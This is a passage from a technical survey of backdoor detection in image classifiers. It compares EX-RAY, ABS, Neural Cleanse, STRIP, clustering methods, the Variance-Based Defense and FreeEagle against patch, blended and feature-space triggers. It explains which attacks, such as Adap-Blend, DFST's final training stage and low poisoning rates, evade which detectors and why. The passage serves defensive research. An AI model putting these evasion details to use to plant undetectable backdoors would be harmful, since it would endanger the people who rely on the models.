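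h(M · g(v) + (1 − M) · g(w)) = V

h((1 − M) · g(v) + M · g(w)) = T

The first line copies the victim's values into the target image, and the second copies the target's values into the victim image. EX-RAY looks for the smallest such mask by minimising

sum(M) + w₁ · CE₁ + w₂ · CE₂

where CE₁ and CE₂ are the cross-entropy losses for the two conditions. Each weight is large while its loss exceeds a threshold and small once the loss falls below it, so the search shrinks the mask only as far as the labels still swap. Every mask value starts at 1. That always meets the conditions, because it exchanges the two images' activations completely. Comparing every victim image with every target image would take m² pairs for m images per class, so EX-RAY pairs them at random and uses each image once.

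EX-RAY requires the swap to work both ways because a natural trigger may hide a feature of the victim class instead of adding one from the target class. Copying only from target to victim can overlook that feature, leaving a clean model flagged. On round 3 patches, this one-way version left 62 false positives, compared with 46 for the full method, and caught almost the same number of backdoored models. Over six TrojAI tests, though, the full method was only 0.4 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the better one-way version.

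### Two neuron masks worked through

The rule for calling a trigger natural is

sum(min(M₁, M₂)) > β · min(sum(M₁), sum(M₂))

The left side measures the overlap by summing the smaller of the two mask values at each neuron. The default for β is 0.8, so the overlap has to exceed 80% of the smaller mask.

Suppose a layer has five neurons, and the first two respond to the symbols on two blue octagons. The table compares M₁ with the masks of two triggers, one resembling the target class's symbol and the other a purple patch.

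| Neuron | M₁, victim and target | M₂, symbol-like trigger | M₂, purple patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Overlap with M₁ | | 1.5 | 0.1 |

For the symbol-like trigger, the overlap of 1.5 exceeds 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28, so EX-RAY classifies the trigger as natural. For the purple patch, the overlap of 0.1 is below 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6, so EX-RAY keeps the alarm unless the check below reverses it.

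A mask that is too large biases the rule towards "natural". If the search had left M₁ at 1 for every neuron, the overlap would equal the whole of M₂, and the rule would classify any trigger as natural. Stopping the search too early can therefore cause EX-RAY to miss a backdoored model.

The masks for a natural trigger can also barely overlap, because the two searches may select different neurons that serve the same function. EX-RAY therefore exchanges the masks, using M₁ to swap victim images with their triggered copies and M₂ to swap victim images with target images. If all four swaps give the intended label more than 80% of the time, it classifies the trigger as natural despite the low overlap. On round 2 patches, this check reduced false positives from 33 to 19 but also lost 8 of 206 correct detections.

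### Results with ABS

Liu and colleagues ran ABS with and without EX-RAY on the training sets of rounds 2 to 4 and on 24 ImageNet models. They set the size bound at 900, 1,600 and 1,200 pixels for the three rounds after studying how ABS behaved on these same models.

| Test | Backdoored models caught, ABS alone → with EX-RAY | Clean models flagged, ABS alone → with EX-RAY | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
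| Round 2, patches | 254 → 198 of 276 | 218 → 19 of 552 | 71.0% → 88.3% |
| Round 2, filters | 260 → 204 of 276 | 293 → 32 of 552 | 62.6% → 87.4% |
| Round 3, patches | 235 → 200 of 252 | 208 → 46 of 504 | 70.2% → 87.0% |
| Round 3, filters | 213 → 149 of 252 | 334 → 39 of 504 | 52.8% → 81.2% |
| Round 4, patches | 137 → 105 of 143 | 355 → 53 of 504 | 44.2% → 85.9% |
| Round 4, filters | 331 → 242 of 361 | 376 → 46 of 504 | 53.1% → 80.9% |
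| ImageNet, patches | 7 → 7 of 7 | 7 → 0 of 17 | 70.8% → 100% |

EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of the false positives and raised accuracy by 17 to 41 percentage points. Liu and colleagues report a small increase in false negatives of 0 to 30%, but that figure is the share of ABS's correct detections that EX-RAY discarded. The number of missed backdoors rose by a much larger percentage, from 22 to 78 on round 2 patches. On round 3 filters, ABS with EX-RAY missed 41% of the backdoored models, compared with 15% for ABS alone.

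The accuracy gains also depend on the proportion of clean models. Each TrojAI test had more clean models than backdoored ones, which favours any method that removes alarms. On round 4 patches, calling every model clean would have been right 78% of the time, far more often than ABS was. If clean and backdoored models count equally, EX-RAY still improves accuracy by between 8 and 20 points in the six TrojAI tests. However, the remaining false alarms can outnumber real detections where backdoored models are rare.

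ABS with EX-RAY also did well on TrojAI's hidden test models, half of them backdoored, after Liu and colleagues had tuned it on the training sets. Giving every model a 0.5 chance of being backdoored results in a cross entropy of 0.693. ABS alone was barely better than this in round 2, at 0.685, and worse in round 4, at 0.894. With EX-RAY, it scored about 0.32 in all three rounds, the best result in rounds 2 and 4.

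Simpler ways of comparing activations were sometimes nearly as accurate as EX-RAY. One selected important neurons with DeepLIFT, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to an output, and then measured how far their values differed. It reached 86.9% accuracy on round 2 filters, half a percentage point below EX-RAY, but only 68.1% on round 3 filters.

### Results with Neural Cleanse and other scanners

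On round 2 patches, EX-RAY cut Neural Cleanse's false positives from 332 to 73, but it also cut correct detections from 180 to 127. The paper's results table lists accuracy as 48.3% before and 73.2% after, which fits these counts if 276 of the models were backdoored. The paper's text gives 44.7% and 70.8% instead. Either way, accuracy rose by about 25 points, but calling every model clean would have scored 66.7%, and Neural Cleanse with EX-RAY still missed more than half of the backdoored models.

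EX-RAY helps less when a scanner already raises few false alarms. A trained classifier from the research institute SRI flagged 17 of 158 clean models and caught 120 of 146 backdoored ones. Adding EX-RAY reduced the false alarms to 9 and the detections to 119.

### Look-alike classes and look-alike triggers

EX-RAY can fail to clear a clean model when two classes are nearly identical. Liu and colleagues give the example of two signs that look alike, including their symbols. Almost any small disturbance can turn one into the other, so the trigger that ABS finds need not resemble the real difference between them. The masks for the trigger and for the real difference have little in common, so EX-RAY keeps the false alarm.

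EX-RAY can also clear a backdoored model when the planted trigger resembles the real difference between the classes. In one TrojAI model, the victim and target signs differed mainly in border color (red or white), and the trigger was a red polygon. EX-RAY treated the polygon as part of the natural difference.

Liu, Shen and colleagues measured this weakness on CIFAR-10 in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, the 2022 version of the paper, using parts of a picture from the target class as triggers. ABS with EX-RAY caught all ten backdoored models when the trigger covered 80 or 120 of the image's 1,024 pixels, eight at 160 and five at 200. The largest trigger also made clean models assign 70% of images to the target class, so the backdoor added little to the effect the trigger already had.

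### Attacks the first scanner missed

EX-RAY examines only the triggers it receives, so it cannot detect a backdoor that the first scanner missed. For example, ABS missed 22 backdoored models on round 2 patches, and they remained undetected after EX-RAY. EX-RAY can also miss a backdoor if the scanner finds a natural trigger in a backdoored model but not the planted one, because it may correctly classify that trigger as natural and clear the model.

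Liu and colleagues therefore recommend setting the first scanner to miss as little as possible and using EX-RAY to remove the extra false alarms. This makes a higher size bound more practical, but some of the extra false positives remain. On round 3 patches, raising the bound from 900 to 1,600 pixels increased the number of backdoored models that the scanner and EX-RAY caught together from 157 to 200, but false positives rose from 19 to 46. In round 2, the same change added 27 false positives and only 12 detections.

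The choice of layer also trades correct detections against false positives. On round 2 patches, EX-RAY kept 215 correct detections and 54 false positives when it compared neurons in a middle layer. It kept 198 and 19 in the second-to-last convolutional layer, which is the default, and 141 and 6 in the last convolutional layer.

A high bound on trigger size helps most with large triggers. In the 2022 tests on composite backdoors, which are triggered when features from two ordinary classes appear together, Liu and colleagues let ABS invert triggers covering up to half the image. ABS with EX-RAY reached 83% to 88% accuracy on five datasets, compared with 58% to 70% for ABS alone at its best bound. On YouTube Face, the number of backdoored models caught rose from 12 to 19 of 20. The combination caught seven more because it used a larger bound and compared features instead of relying on small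 trigger size, not because EX-RAY recovered models that ABS had rejected. It also reached 82.5% accuracy on warping triggers and 87.5% on input-dependent ones, though with only about 20 backdoored models of each kind.

EX-RAY adds relatively little time to a scan. On TrojAI models, ABS took an average of 337 seconds per model and produced 8.5 triggers, and EX-RAY added 95 seconds.

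## Blending triggers: which detectors fail and why

Most of the tests described so far used patches, which change a few pixels completely. A blending trigger changes every pixel slightly. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, tried it on face recognition systems, with a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise as the pattern. They mix a pattern k into a picture x as follows:

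x′ = α · k + (1 − α) · x

Blending uses the earlier formula for triggered images with the same weight, the opacity α, at every pixel. Each pixel's value changes by α · (k − x), so at 20% opacity no pixel can change by more than a fifth of the range from black to white.

A blended trigger changes each colour value only slightly, but the changes add up to more than those made by a patch. Tajalli and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, the largest change to any colour value averaged 0.19 of the full range for a blend and 0.81 for a patch. The changes to all the colour values in a picture added up to 230 for the blend and 13 for the patch.

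Some papers use "Blended" for a different trigger. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) uses it for a 3 × 3 patch mixed in at 20%, which changes only nine of a picture's 1,024 pixels. Good results on that trigger are weak evidence of how well a detector handles whole-image blends.

### Neural Cleanse: a large mask, or a smaller substitute

Neural Cleanse looks for a label with an unusually small mask norm. On a 32 × 32 image, an opaque 3 × 3 patch needs a mask with a norm of 9, while a whole-image blend at 20% opacity corresponds to a norm of about 205 (0.2 × 1,024). The largest white square that Neural Cleanse detected on GTSRB, 14 × 14 pixels, had a norm of 196. By that measure, the blend is slightly too large to detect. A fainter blend has a smaller norm, 102 at 10% opacity and 51 at 5%, so the size test should detect it more easily.

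This calculation assumes that the search recovers the attacker's own mask, but it can instead find any smaller change that forces the label. For example, if a pixel is mid-grey (0.5) in the picture and light grey (0.7) in the pattern, blending at 20% gives 0.54. The search can reach the same value with pure white at only 8% opacity. If it could do this at every pixel, the norm would drop from 205 to 82. It can also leave out parts of the pattern that aren't needed to force the label, as it did with the large PubFig trigger.

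Measurements suggest that such substitutes are common, at least at high poisoning rates. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained 256 backdoored models for each dataset and trigger type, and 256 clean models for each dataset. The patches measured 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 pixels, and the blends were random noise at 5% to 20% opacity. Poisoning rates ranged from 5% to 50%. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for telling backdoored models from clean ones.

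| Detector | MNIST, patch | MNIST, blend | CIFAR-10, patch | CIFAR-10, blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| STRIP | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Activation clustering | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Spectral signatures | 0.56 | 0.50 or less | 0.88 | 0.59 |

Neural Cleanse did about as well on blended triggers as on patches. On CIFAR-10 it performed close to chance on both, so blending does not explain its poor result there.

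Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, report that Neural Cleanse detected blends in 82% of scans on CIFAR-10 but raised false alarms in 28% of scans of clean models. They cite the Neural Cleanse paper as the source of their blending trigger. That paper's mask can cover any part of an image, so the trigger they tested may not have been blended across the whole image.

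Neural Cleanse did much worse when there was little poison. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, poisoned only 150 CIFAR-10 training images (0.3%), using a trigger blended in at 20% opacity. Neural Cleanse and its repair step lowered this attack's success rate only from 89.0% to 87.5%, but lowered a patch attack's from 99.9% to 1.7%. Either Neural Cleanse did not flag the target label, or the trigger it reconstructed was too unlike the real one for the repair to work.

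### STRIP: diluting a faint pattern

STRIP overlays clean pictures on the incoming one, which dilutes a blend a second time. If both pictures get equal weight and c is the clean one, each copy is

0.5 · (0.8x + 0.2k) + 0.5c = 0.4x + 0.1k + 0.5c

The pattern now makes up 10% of the copy, and ordinary picture content makes up the other 90%. An opaque patch also loses half its strength, but it still makes up half of the area it covers. If the incoming picture has a weight of 0.7 instead, the blended pattern makes up 14% of the copy.

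A model that learned the pattern at 20% opacity may not respond to it at 10%. The lower opacity alone does not prove that STRIP will fail, though, because the model can combine weak evidence from 1,024 pixels instead of nine.

STRIP did worse on blends than on patches in both direct comparisons. Qi, Xie and colleagues set it to reject 10% of clean images. It caught every patched image but only 14.3% of blended ones, little better than rejecting images at random. When they used it to screen the training images instead, it found 17.3% of the blended ones.

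The drop was smaller in tests by Xu and colleagues, especially on CIFAR-10. They used STRIP to scan models by averaging its scores over the training images, a use they warn it was not designed for. Their results still suggest that STRIP can detect some blended triggers. Trigger size does not seem to be the obstacle, since STRIP caught every digit carrying a heart-shaped trigger as large as the image in Gao and colleagues' tests.

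### ABS: a limit the blend exceeds

ABS should be able to identify the neuron compromised by a blending trigger, because it stimulates neurons directly. But it then limits the size of the trigger it searches for, which makes blends difficult to detect.

The main evaluation of ABS limited inverted triggers to 6% of the image, or about 61 pixels on a 32 × 32 picture. If ABS adds up mask values as Neural Cleanse does, a full-image blend at 20% opacity counts as 20% of the image, more than three times the limit. The search could then find only part of the pattern or a smaller substitute. When Liu, Lee and colleagues applied this limit to patches covering 14% or 25% of the image, the inverted triggers' success rates were far too low for ABS to flag the models.

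A limit of 25% would allow for the blend but produce more false alarms. Searching for filters is also unlikely to help, because a filter can darken or tint a picture but cannot add a cartoon to it.

ABS did score well on two faint perturbations in its original evaluation, but these needed a poisoning rate of 50%.

### Activation clustering and spectral signatures: separation inside the network

A faint pattern in the picture can still produce a strong response inside the network. Tajalli and colleagues compared the silhouette scores of patches and blends at a 5% poisoning rate. Imagenette is a set of larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes.

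| Dataset | Patch | Blend | Attack success of blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.507 | 0.473 | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.511 | 0.435 | 99.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.295 | 0.339 | 99.4% |
| Imagenette | 0.588 | 0.022 | 98.9% |

On three of the four datasets, blended images separated from clean ones about as well as patched images did. In a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, blended images separated better than patched ones, scoring 0.433 compared with 0.263. Blending alone therefore does not defeat detectors that rely on separation.

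Imagenette is the exception. The backdoor worked on 98.9% of triggered images, so a failed attack cannot explain it, and the cause is unclear. Tajalli and colleagues also measured the distance between triggered and clean test images along the directions that best separate them. On Imagenette this distance was 1.60 for the blend and 1.78 for the patch, so the two groups still differed, but they did not form the two compact clusters that k-means needs.

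Qi, Xie and colleagues tested whether the detectors could remove the poison from an ordinary blend attack and from Adap-Blend, a variant designed to weaken separation. The table shows the share of mislabelled poisoned images that each method removed. The poisoning rate was 0.3% unless the table lists another rate. For Adap-Blend, this rate counts only mislabelled images.

| Dataset | Trigger | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
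|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 100% | 98.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blend | 0% | 53.8% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.6% | Blend | 85.3% | 67.0% | 98.7% |
| GTSRB | Blend | 84.8% | 70.9% | 0% |
| Imagenette | Blend | 0% | 21.4% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adap-Blend | 0% | 13.3% | 6.9% |
| GTSRB | Adap-Blend | 0% | 43.0% | 0% |
| Imagenette | Adap-Blend | 0% | 7.1% | 0% |

These figures favour the detectors because Qi, Xie and colleagues reported the better result wherever data augmentation (random flips, crops or rotations) affected the outcome. Each figure is an average over three models.

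On CIFAR-10, activation clustering found none of the poisoned images when there were 150 and 85.3% of them when there were 300. This fits the tendency of k-means to miss small clusters. But activation clustering also removed 16.1% of the clean images. The test discarded clusters that made up less than 35% of their class, so each of the ten classes could lose at most about 3.5% of the training set. Activation clustering must therefore have discarded clusters in at least about half the classes, although only one was poisoned.

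Spectral signatures removed just over half of the 150 blended images, and after retraining, the attack still succeeded on 58.6% of triggered images.

SPECTRE did best on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette but removed none of the poison on GTSRB, where activation clustering removed 84.8%. SPECTRE cleans only the label it predicts is the target, so a wrong prediction would explain its failure on GTSRB. Running both methods would have removed most of the poison from ordinary blends on all three datasets.

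### Variants designed to weaken separation

Running both methods would not have helped against Adap-Blend. On CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded 69.0% of the time after filtering with SPECTRE and retraining, compared with 5.7% for the ordinary blend. Switching to VGG-16 helped only spectral signatures, which removed 59.3% of the poison, while activation clustering and SPECTRE again removed none. STRIP, which screens live inputs, did no better, catching 7.4% of the triggered pictures while rejecting 10% of the clean ones.

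In this test, the variant succeeded on 76.5% of triggered images before any defence, compared with 89.0% for the ordinary blend. On CIFAR-100, however, Tajalli and colleagues measured an Adap-Blend backdoor that combined a 90.6% success rate with weak separation (a silhouette score of 0.038).

On Imagenette, the ordinary blend scored 0.022, slightly lower than Adap-Blend's 0.063. Poisoned samples can therefore be hard to separate from clean ones even if the attacker did not try to hide them.

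### The Variance-Based Defense

*Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani, 2025) looks for the trigger pattern in the pixels. If an attacker mixes the same pattern into many images, the pixels it covers vary less from one image to the next. At opacity α, their variance falls to (1 − α)² times its usual value. An opaque trigger leaves no variance, while opacities of 50%, 20% and 10% leave 25%, 64% and 81% of the usual variance.

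The method screens a training set and needs no clean data:

1. Train a very small network on the data. It should learn the trigger easily but classify ordinary images poorly.
2. For each label, take the 20 images that it classifies correctly with the most confidence as suspected poison.
3. Find the pixel that most affects the network's output on these images. Treat the label as suspect if the pixel matters to a different degree in the images that the network is least sure about.
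4. Build a candidate trigger from pixels that affect the output strongly and vary little among the suspected images.
5. Paste the candidate onto images from other classes and discard it if too few change to the suspect label.
6. Train a separate classifier to recognise each remaining trigger, and remove the images in which it finds one.

Aseervatham and colleagues ran 80 experiments on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet with a poisoning rate of 10%, repeating each five times. They used all-to-one and all-to-all rules, with trigger opacities of 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%. They compared their method with Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), which picks out images that the network fits unusually well; SCAn, which models each class's activations as a mixture of two groups; and AGPD. SCAn and AGPD also received ten clean images per class.

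The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged images that are poisoned with the share of poisoned images that the method flags. A score of 100% is perfect. The first four rows are averages over opacities of 10%, 20% and 50%.

| Test | Variance-Based Defense | ABL | AGPD | SCAn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all-to-one | 96.3% | 76.5% | 90.4% | 96.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, all-to-one | 91.6% | 85.7% | 72.4% | 84.2% |
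| CIFAR-10, all-to-all | 73.3% | 37.1% | 76.8% | 0.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, all-to-all | 17.2% | 16.3% | 28.3% | 0% |
| All 80 experiments, including opaque triggers | 78.7% | 62.5% | 70.8% | 55.4% |

The Variance-Based Defense's overall lead depends partly on the 20 experiments with opaque triggers. In the 60 with blended triggers, it averaged 74.5% and AGPD averaged 69.9%. AGPD did better on all-to-all blends, and SCAn nearly matched the Variance-Based Defense on all-to-one blends on CIFAR-10.

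The Variance-Based Defense did worst on faint patterns, as the variance calculation predicts. Under the all-to-all rule on CIFAR-10, it scored 91.7% at 50% opacity, 72.1% at 20% and 56.2% at 10%. On Tiny ImageNet, its scores at the same opacities were 42.6%, 9.2% and 0%.

These experiments are also a limited test of whole-image blends. Most of the triggers were 3 × 3 patches, and only one, a large cartoon cat, spanned the image. It was used in six of the 60 blended experiments, and the published averages combine it with the smaller triggers. The method assumes a small pattern. A blend with equal opacity everywhere lowers the variance of every pixel by the same factor, which cancels out when the method rescales the variances to a range from 0 to 1. The variance map would then not show where the trigger is, and detection would depend on the other steps.

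### Verdict on each detector

This table covers whole-image blends only.

| Detector | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | About as good on blends as on patches at poisoning rates of 5% or more, but its repair failed at 0.3% | The size of the attacker's mask predicts a miss, unless the search finds a smaller substitute |
| STRIP | Weaker on blends than on patches, and close to random rejection in one test | Dilution by the overlaid pictures is the likely cause |
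| ABS | Good results on faint perturbations at a 50% poisoning rate | Likely to miss blends if its size limit is tight |
| EX-RAY | No separate result for blends | Cannot detect a blend unless the first scanner finds a trigger for it |
| Activation clustering | Worked on GTSRB, and on CIFAR-10 with 300 poisoned images but not 150. Failed on Imagenette and against Adap-Blend | Small or loosely grouped sets of poisoned images are the likely cause of the failures |
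| Spectral signatures | Removed 21% to 71% of ordinary blends, and usually less of Adap-Blend | Partial removal will often leave a working backdoor |

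## Feature-space triggers: which detectors fail and why

A feature-space trigger changes each picture in a way that depends on what the picture shows, whereas a blending trigger mixes the same pattern into every picture. *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines a trigger as feature-space if the difference between the triggered and original pictures varies from picture to picture. Read literally, this definition also covers patches, because the change a patch makes depends on the pixels underneath it. For a detector, it matters more whether one mask and one pattern can describe the trigger, because Neural Cleanse searches for such a pair.

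### From photo filters to learned styles

Filters are the simplest feature-space triggers. They compute each pixel's new colour from its old colour or the colours around it. Fu and colleagues used a vintage-photo filter on colour pictures and a photographic negative on handwritten digits. Bpp, a related attack, reduces the number of colour levels in the picture.

WaNet warps the image slightly, moving its content to nearby pixels. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) calls this trigger input-agnostic because the warp does not depend on the image. The pixel values it produces still depend on the image.

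Input-dependent triggers use a different pattern for each picture. The best-known example is the input-aware dynamic attack (IAD). Composite triggers combine ordinary features from two classes, as in a picture that is half car and half frog. DFST (deep feature space trojan), the attack that Cheng and colleagues tested, uses a neural network to redraw the whole picture in a learned style, so that a traffic sign looks as if it were photographed at sunrise.

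These triggers range from almost invisible to very large. Tajalli and colleagues added up the changes to all the colour values in each CIFAR-10 picture. The total averaged 25 for Bpp, 47 for WaNet and 487 for DFST, compared with 230 for a blend.

### Why one mask and one pattern do not fit

The Neural Cleanse formula, x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · t, uses the same mask m and pattern t for every image. Each pixel's new value is therefore a linear function of its old value alone, with a slope of 1 − m, between 0 and 1.

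Some filters fit this formula. Darkening a picture by 20% multiplies every value by 0.8, which is the same as blending in a black pattern with m = 0.2. Turning a picture into a negative doesn't fit, because changing 0.2 to 0.8 and 0.8 to 0.2 gives a slope of −1, which would require m = 2. Increasing contrast doesn't fit either, because the slope is above 1 and m would have to be negative.

The formula cannot reproduce a warp, because a warped pixel takes its new value from nearby pixels. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.2 in two pictures, but its right-hand neighbour is 0.9 in one and 0.4 in the other. If the warp moves the content one pixel to the left, the pixel becomes 0.9 in the first picture and 0.4 in the second. The formula gives the pixel the same value in both pictures, whatever m and t are. The filter search in ABS cannot reproduce this shift either, because it can use the largest,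 smallest and average values around a pixel but cannot pick out the neighbour on the right.

A detector can succeed without reproducing the trigger. Neural Cleanse only needs to find a small fixed pattern that forces the target label, and one may exist if the model has learned a part of the trigger that a fixed pattern can imitate, such as a tint. Only tests can show how often this happens.

### Neural Cleanse and ABS on learned styles

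Cheng and colleagues tested DFST on nine models that classified small photographs, traffic signs, faces or ImageNet pictures. After the initial poisoning, the backdoors worked on 85% to almost 100% of triggered pictures. Neural Cleanse gave the nine models anomaly indexes between 1.31 and 1.92, all below the alarm level of 2. They argue that this happens because the trigger changes the style of the whole picture, so the pattern Neural Cleanse finds for the target label is about as large as those for other labels. They report no indexes for clean models, so it is unclear whether a lower alarm level would have helped.

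ABS caught five of the nine models before the attack's final training stage and none after it. That stage retrains the model to rely less on simple features of the trigger. The five it caught all classified CIFAR-10 photographs or traffic signs. The four it missed before that stage were one traffic-sign model and all three models that used larger pictures.

ABS could detect some of these models because they had learned only part of the style. In one example, a simple purplish tint triggered the backdoor as well as the full sunrise style did, and ABS could reconstruct a filter equivalent to that tint. After the final stage, the model relied on combinations of neurons. ABS assumes that a single neuron is enough to activate the backdoor, so the triggers it inverted no longer worked.

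A detector trained on known attacks also failed against DFST. Universal Litmus Patterns uses a set of test images, learned from many clean and backdoored models, on which the two kinds of model give different outputs. Cheng and colleagues trained it on 1,000 models from the first TrojAI round, where it reached 95% accuracy, but it missed all three DFST models on which they could run it.

### EX-RAY on warps, mixed classes and hidden triggers

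EX-RAY can help with feature-space triggers because the trigger it examines doesn't have to resemble the attacker's. If ABS finds any patch that forces the target label, EX-RAY can check whether the patch works through the features that normally separate the original class from the target class. A patch that works through other features is evidence of a backdoor, even if the real trigger is a warp.

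The EX-RAY tests used WaNet for warping triggers and IAD for input-dependent triggers, both on CIFAR-10, with a size limit of 12.5% of the image. ABS with EX-RAY caught 17 of 20 models backdoored with IAD and flagged 2 of 20 clean ones. The published counts for WaNet do not add up to 20 models of each kind, so only the accuracy of 82.5% is usable.

The benefit of adding EX-RAY was clearest for composite triggers. Of 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 models, TABOR caught 3, Neural Cleanse caught 7, Neural Cleanse with EX-RAY caught 14, and ABS with EX-RAY caught 17. Among 20 clean models, TABOR raised no false alarms and the other three raised 3 or 4 each. TABOR's result is generous because the testers chose the threshold that best separated these same models.

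The same tests included hidden triggers, which are not feature-space triggers because the attacker activates the backdoor with an ordinary patch. The patch is hidden only from people who inspect the training images. On ImageNet, ABS alone caught 12 of 17 backdoored models and flagged 6 of 17 clean ones. With EX-RAY and a size limit of about 63 × 63 pixels, it caught 15 and flagged 3.

None of these tests included DFST. ABS found no working trigger in any of the nine DFST models after their final training stage, so EX-RAY would have had no trigger from ABS to check.

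### Feature-space triggers are not hidden in the features

The term "feature-space trigger" describes only how the trigger changes the input. It does not imply that poisoned images resemble clean ones inside the network. Tajalli and colleagues used the silhouette score to measure how well poisoned and clean samples separate inside a ResNet18 network at a 5% poisoning rate.

| Dataset | Patch | WaNet | Bpp | DFST |
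|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.507 | 0.382 | 0.500 | 0.519 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.511 | 0.492 | 0.527 | 0.509 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.295 | 0.342 | 0.433 | 0.485 |
| Imagenette | 0.588 | 0.557 | 0.607 | 0.640 |

Neural Cleanse and ABS missed DFST in all nine finished models. Yet DFST separated from clean data at least as well as a patch did on three of the four datasets, and almost as well on CIFAR-100. All the backdoors in the table worked on more than 97% of triggered images, except Bpp on Imagenette (74%). At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, DFST still scored between 0.261 and 0.730 and worked almost every time.

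WaNet's lower silhouette score on CIFAR-10 may understate how well its poisoned samples separate from clean ones. Tajalli and colleagues found that the poisoned samples form subgroups according to their original class. The silhouette score treats them all as one group, so scattered subgroups lower it even if each one is far from the clean samples. The scattering could still be a problem for activation clustering, which splits a class into only two clusters.

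In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern using a different method. They divided the features in a network's last internal layer into a part that supports correct answers and a remainder, then classified pictures from the remainder alone. For a patch backdoor the loss was 0.26, so the model still classified most pictures correctly. For WaNet, IAD and Bpp the loss was between 2.25 and 2.80. The features of these backdoors were therefore much more distinct than those of the patch.

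Screening the training data may catch triggers that model scanners miss, but there is less direct evidence for this, and the rotation backdoor in *Just Rotate it* survived screening with spectral signatures and retraining. Across ten attacks, Tajalli and colleagues found that the results of sample detectors, including spectral signatures, were most closely associated with measures of separation inside the network. They warn that no single measure predicts the outcome for every defence.

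The defender also needs the training data. A DFST attacker controls the training and hands over a finished model, so the buyer never sees the poisoned pictures. If sunrise-style poison instead gets into a dataset that the defender collects and trains on, the defender can screen the data, and the attacker cannot run the final training stage that defeated ABS.

### FreeEagle looks past the trigger

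Fu and colleagues' detector, FreeEagle, examines only the later layers of a network. It needs no pictures and does not try to reconstruct the trigger. It assumes that the early layers turn a trigger of any form into some set of internal features, and that the later layers must then give those features priority over the features of the picture's true class.

1. Split the network at a layer that is well away from the output but not too close to the input (the 8th layer of VGG-16 or the 10th of ResNet-50, for example).
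2. For each class c, search for an artificial set of activations r that the later layers confidently assign to c.
3. Feed each set of activations through the later layers and record the small probabilities given to all the other classes.
4. For each class, average the probabilities it received from the other classes' activations.
5. Check whether one class has an unusually high average.

The search in step 2 minimises

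cross entropy(later layers(r), c) + 0.005 · ‖r‖₂

The second term keeps the activations small. FreeEagle runs the search twice for each class and averages the results.

If max is the highest class average and Q₁ and Q₃ are the first and third quartiles of all the averages, the anomaly score is

A = (max − Q₃) / (Q₃ − Q₁)

Suppose Q₁ is 0.001, Q₃ is 0.003 and the highest average is 0.005. The score is then 1, which Fu and colleagues consider typical of a clean model for colour images. If a backdoor raised the highest average to 0.015, the score would be 6.

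A backdoor can also lower the score. For example, cats and dogs look alike, so the cat class may already have a high average in a clean model. A weak backdoor then gives a second class a high average, which raises Q₃ and makes the highest average stand out less. FreeEagle therefore flags models whose scores are far above or below the typical clean value.

The table shows the share of backdoored models that each detector caught, at false positive rates of at most 5%. ANP is a pruning method that Fu and colleagues adapted for detection. It perturbs a model's neurons and flags the model if its accuracy falls sharply. ImageNet-R here is a 20-class set of ImageNet photographs. The filter backdoors are all-to-one.

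| Trigger and dataset | FreeEagle | Neural Cleanse | ABS | STRIP | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, GTSRB | 100% | 51% | 34% | 34% | 53% |
| Filter, ImageNet-R | 99% | 23% | 73% | 14% | 74% |
| Filter, CIFAR-10 | 85% | 13% | 21% | 10% | 77% |
| Filter, MNIST | 79% | 32% | 23% | 0% | 73% |
| Meadow, ImageNet-R | 62% | 0% | 31% | 8% | 10% |
| Composite, CIFAR-10 | 86% | 0% | 16% | 0% | 90% |

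FreeEagle did best in every row except the last, even though it needs no images and ANP, Neural Cleanse, ABS and STRIP all had clean ones. DF-TND, an earlier scanner that also needs no images, detected 90% of the filter backdoors on ImageNet-R but none on CIFAR-10 or MNIST.

ABS did much worse on filter triggers here than in its developers' tests, but the developers used different filters and reported how often inverted triggers worked rather than how many models ABS flagged.

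STRIP normally detects triggered inputs, but Fu and colleagues ran it on triggered pictures to detect backdoored models. It probably does poorly on filters because the pictures it overlays do not carry the filter, so each blended copy is only partly filtered. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. In a separate evaluation of live inputs, STRIP missed 99.95% of the pictures with a filter trigger.

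Fu and colleagues call the meadow a "natural trigger", but an attacker planted it, unlike the natural triggers in clean models that EX-RAY is meant to dismiss. The backdoor works only on sheep, while Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that works on every class. That mismatch alone could explain Neural Cleanse's score of zero.

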